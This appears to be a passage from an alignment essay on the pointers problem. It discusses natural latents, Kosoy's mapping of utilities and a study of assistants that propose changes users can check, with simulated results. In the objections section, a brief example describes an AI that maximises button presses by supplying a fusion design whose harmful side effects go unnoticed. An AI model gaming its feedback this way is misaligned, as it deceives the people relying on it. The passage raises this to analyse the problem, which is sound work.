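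In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy suggests treating the person as still learning about the world, with a rough picture of what exists that leaves most of the details open. Each detailed hypothesis comes with a map ι from its states to states of the rough picture. If r gives the utility of a state in the rough picture, the utility of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)), so it is defined whichever hypothesis is true. The helper should use the person's prior probabilities as well as their utility, and can still do better than the person because it has other sources of information, including more computing power. The rough picture never changes, so if it includes ghosts, every hypothesis must include something that corresponds to them.

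### When two agents must share a latent

Under some conditions, a helper's model is certain to contain what the person cares about. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may explain these observations with completely different latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

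- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. You can estimate it very precisely from any moderately large region of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of another far away.

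Suppose Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. A natural latent is enough because Bob's latent must carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's latent can be determined from either part alone, so it belongs to that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. The converse holds because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

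This partly answers the worry about the gambler who wants a fair die and switches to a model without a variable for the die's bias. Over a thousand rolls, the bias is approximately natural between the first 500 and the last 500, so the gambler can closely approximate it from either half.

Few latents are exactly natural, but the result also holds approximately. Suppose mediation holds exactly and either part alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). Then Bob's latent leaves at most 2ε bits. For example, suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and does the same again. The second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, so the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

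For Ana, whether gladness is natural depends on how much her sister shows it. When Ana goes by train, her uncertainty about her sister's gladness is 0.81 bits, and seeing whether her sister smiles reduces it to 0.57. If X₁ and X₂ are each a single clue as informative as the smile, the limit of 2ε is 1.15 bits, more than her initial uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If each part contains five such clues, ε falls to 0.17 and the limit to 0.35. An assistant whose latent explained how the two sets of clues were connected would then have most of the information about whether her sister was glad.

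A natural latent doesn't always exist. In Wentworth's example of the person who went missing ten years ago, the agents may have no observations that determine whether that person is happy. The theorem also assumes that the agents agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ and make the same predictions about them, but a helper is often useful because it predicts better. The theorem guarantees only that Alice's latent is some function of Bob's. The agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. The theorem also doesn't imply that the things people value are natural latents. The best reason to hope they are is that people manage to talk to one another about them.

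### Proposing what a person can check

A helper can also leave the final decision to the person and concentrate on making good proposals. This works only if the person can evaluate them. A programmer may reject a sweeping rewrite that would improve the code because it would take too long to check, and accept a small patch instead. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability that a user accepts a proposal as

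P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here ΔV is how much better the proposed state is by the user's values, d is the distance between the proposed state and the current one, and g converts that distance into difficulty. ρ is how strongly difficulty puts the user off, and κ is how consistently the user responds to the balance of value and difficulty. The assistant starts with probabilities for the user's preferences and for ρ and κ, and revises them after each response. A rejection may mean that the proposal was bad or that it was too hard to check.

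Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the proposal that teaches the assistant most about ρ is always one that the user will probably reject. If ΔV = d, g(d) = d², ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1, for example, the user is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at distance 2. The most informative distance is about 3, where the user accepts only about 17% of the time. The value of ρ has little effect on the response to a tiny change, and the user almost always rejects a huge change whatever ρ is.

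Their planner, PROSE-PLAN, looks two proposals ahead. For each possible first proposal, it works out what it would learn from an acceptance or a rejection and what it would then propose. They tested it on simulated users in two tasks. In the corridor task, the user wants to reach the end of one of four branches, and the assistant has five proposals to find out which and get there. In the two-step task, there are two goals, worth 5 and 4 to the user, and a stopping point on the way to each. Proposing a goal immediately looks attractive, but proposing a stopping point reveals which goal the user prefers. The table shows how often the user reached the preferred goal in 200 runs, with a high value of ρ in the corridor task:

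| Assistant | Corridor task | Two-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one proposal ahead | 21.5% | 55.0% |
| Looks two ahead but ignores what it would learn | not tested | 55.5% |
| PROSE-PLAN | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Already knows the user's preferences, ρ and κ | 99.0% | 99.5% |

In the two-step task, PROSE-PLAN always began with a stopping point, while the two assistants above it in the table never did. The improvement therefore came from planning to learn rather than from looking further ahead. In the corridor task, PROSE-PLAN had no advantage when distant proposals were easier to evaluate, or when progress along the shared part of the corridor was already valuable enough.

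All the users were simulated, and they responded according to the same formula that the assistant used to predict them. The formula also leaves out siren worlds, which look good but are bad. Difficulty makes these users reject good proposals, but it never makes a bad proposal look good, because ΔV is always the true difference in value. A real user who can inspect only ten of a hundred features may accept a plan that neglects the other ninety.

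### Two objections

One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that it conflates the problem of getting an agent to understand a human concept with the problem of getting it to care. For example, you could talk to an alien about human happiness until you both understood the concept in the same way, and the alien might still not care whether humans are happy. The commenter thought that an advanced AI would understand our concepts when we expressed them in English, and that designing feedback to make it care about them was a separate task.

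Wentworth replied that even if a matching variable exists somewhere in the AI, we still have to pick it out, whether by commands, labelled examples or finding the right neurons, and each method can pick out the wrong thing. Suppose an AI learns to maximise how often someone presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. Wentworth agreed that getting an AI to follow a correct specification is a further problem. The two sides differ partly over where to draw the boundary between these problems, but the button example shows that understanding a request doesn't make the feedback accurate.

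Another commenter denied that people have a single set of true values. How we describe a person's values depends on how we choose to model the person, just as pi has no one true fraction and the best one to use depends on what we need it for. The fraction 22/7 is easier to remember, while 355/113 is more accurate.

Wentworth granted that human values are probably only partially ordered, so some pairs of options have no ranking. But he replied that we can represent a partial order as a group of agents with complete rankings, where one option is better than another only if all the agents agree. Each agent still cares about latents, so the pointers problem remains. He also compared a person to a robot with a utility function written into its code. We could describe the robot's circuits as having various goals, but "the utility function I wrote into it" still refers to one definite thing. I find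 the first reply more convincing, because the robot comparison assumes that people have something like the written function, which the commenter denies.

Suppose Ana's values determine only that w is between 1 and 10. Then, for every w in that range, sending the doctor is better if p is below 0.2, and finding the connection is better if p is above 0.92. For p between 0.2 and 0.92, her values don't determine which is better. The assistant no longer needs an exact w, but it still has to estimate p, which requires knowing what Ana would count as the stranger being well.
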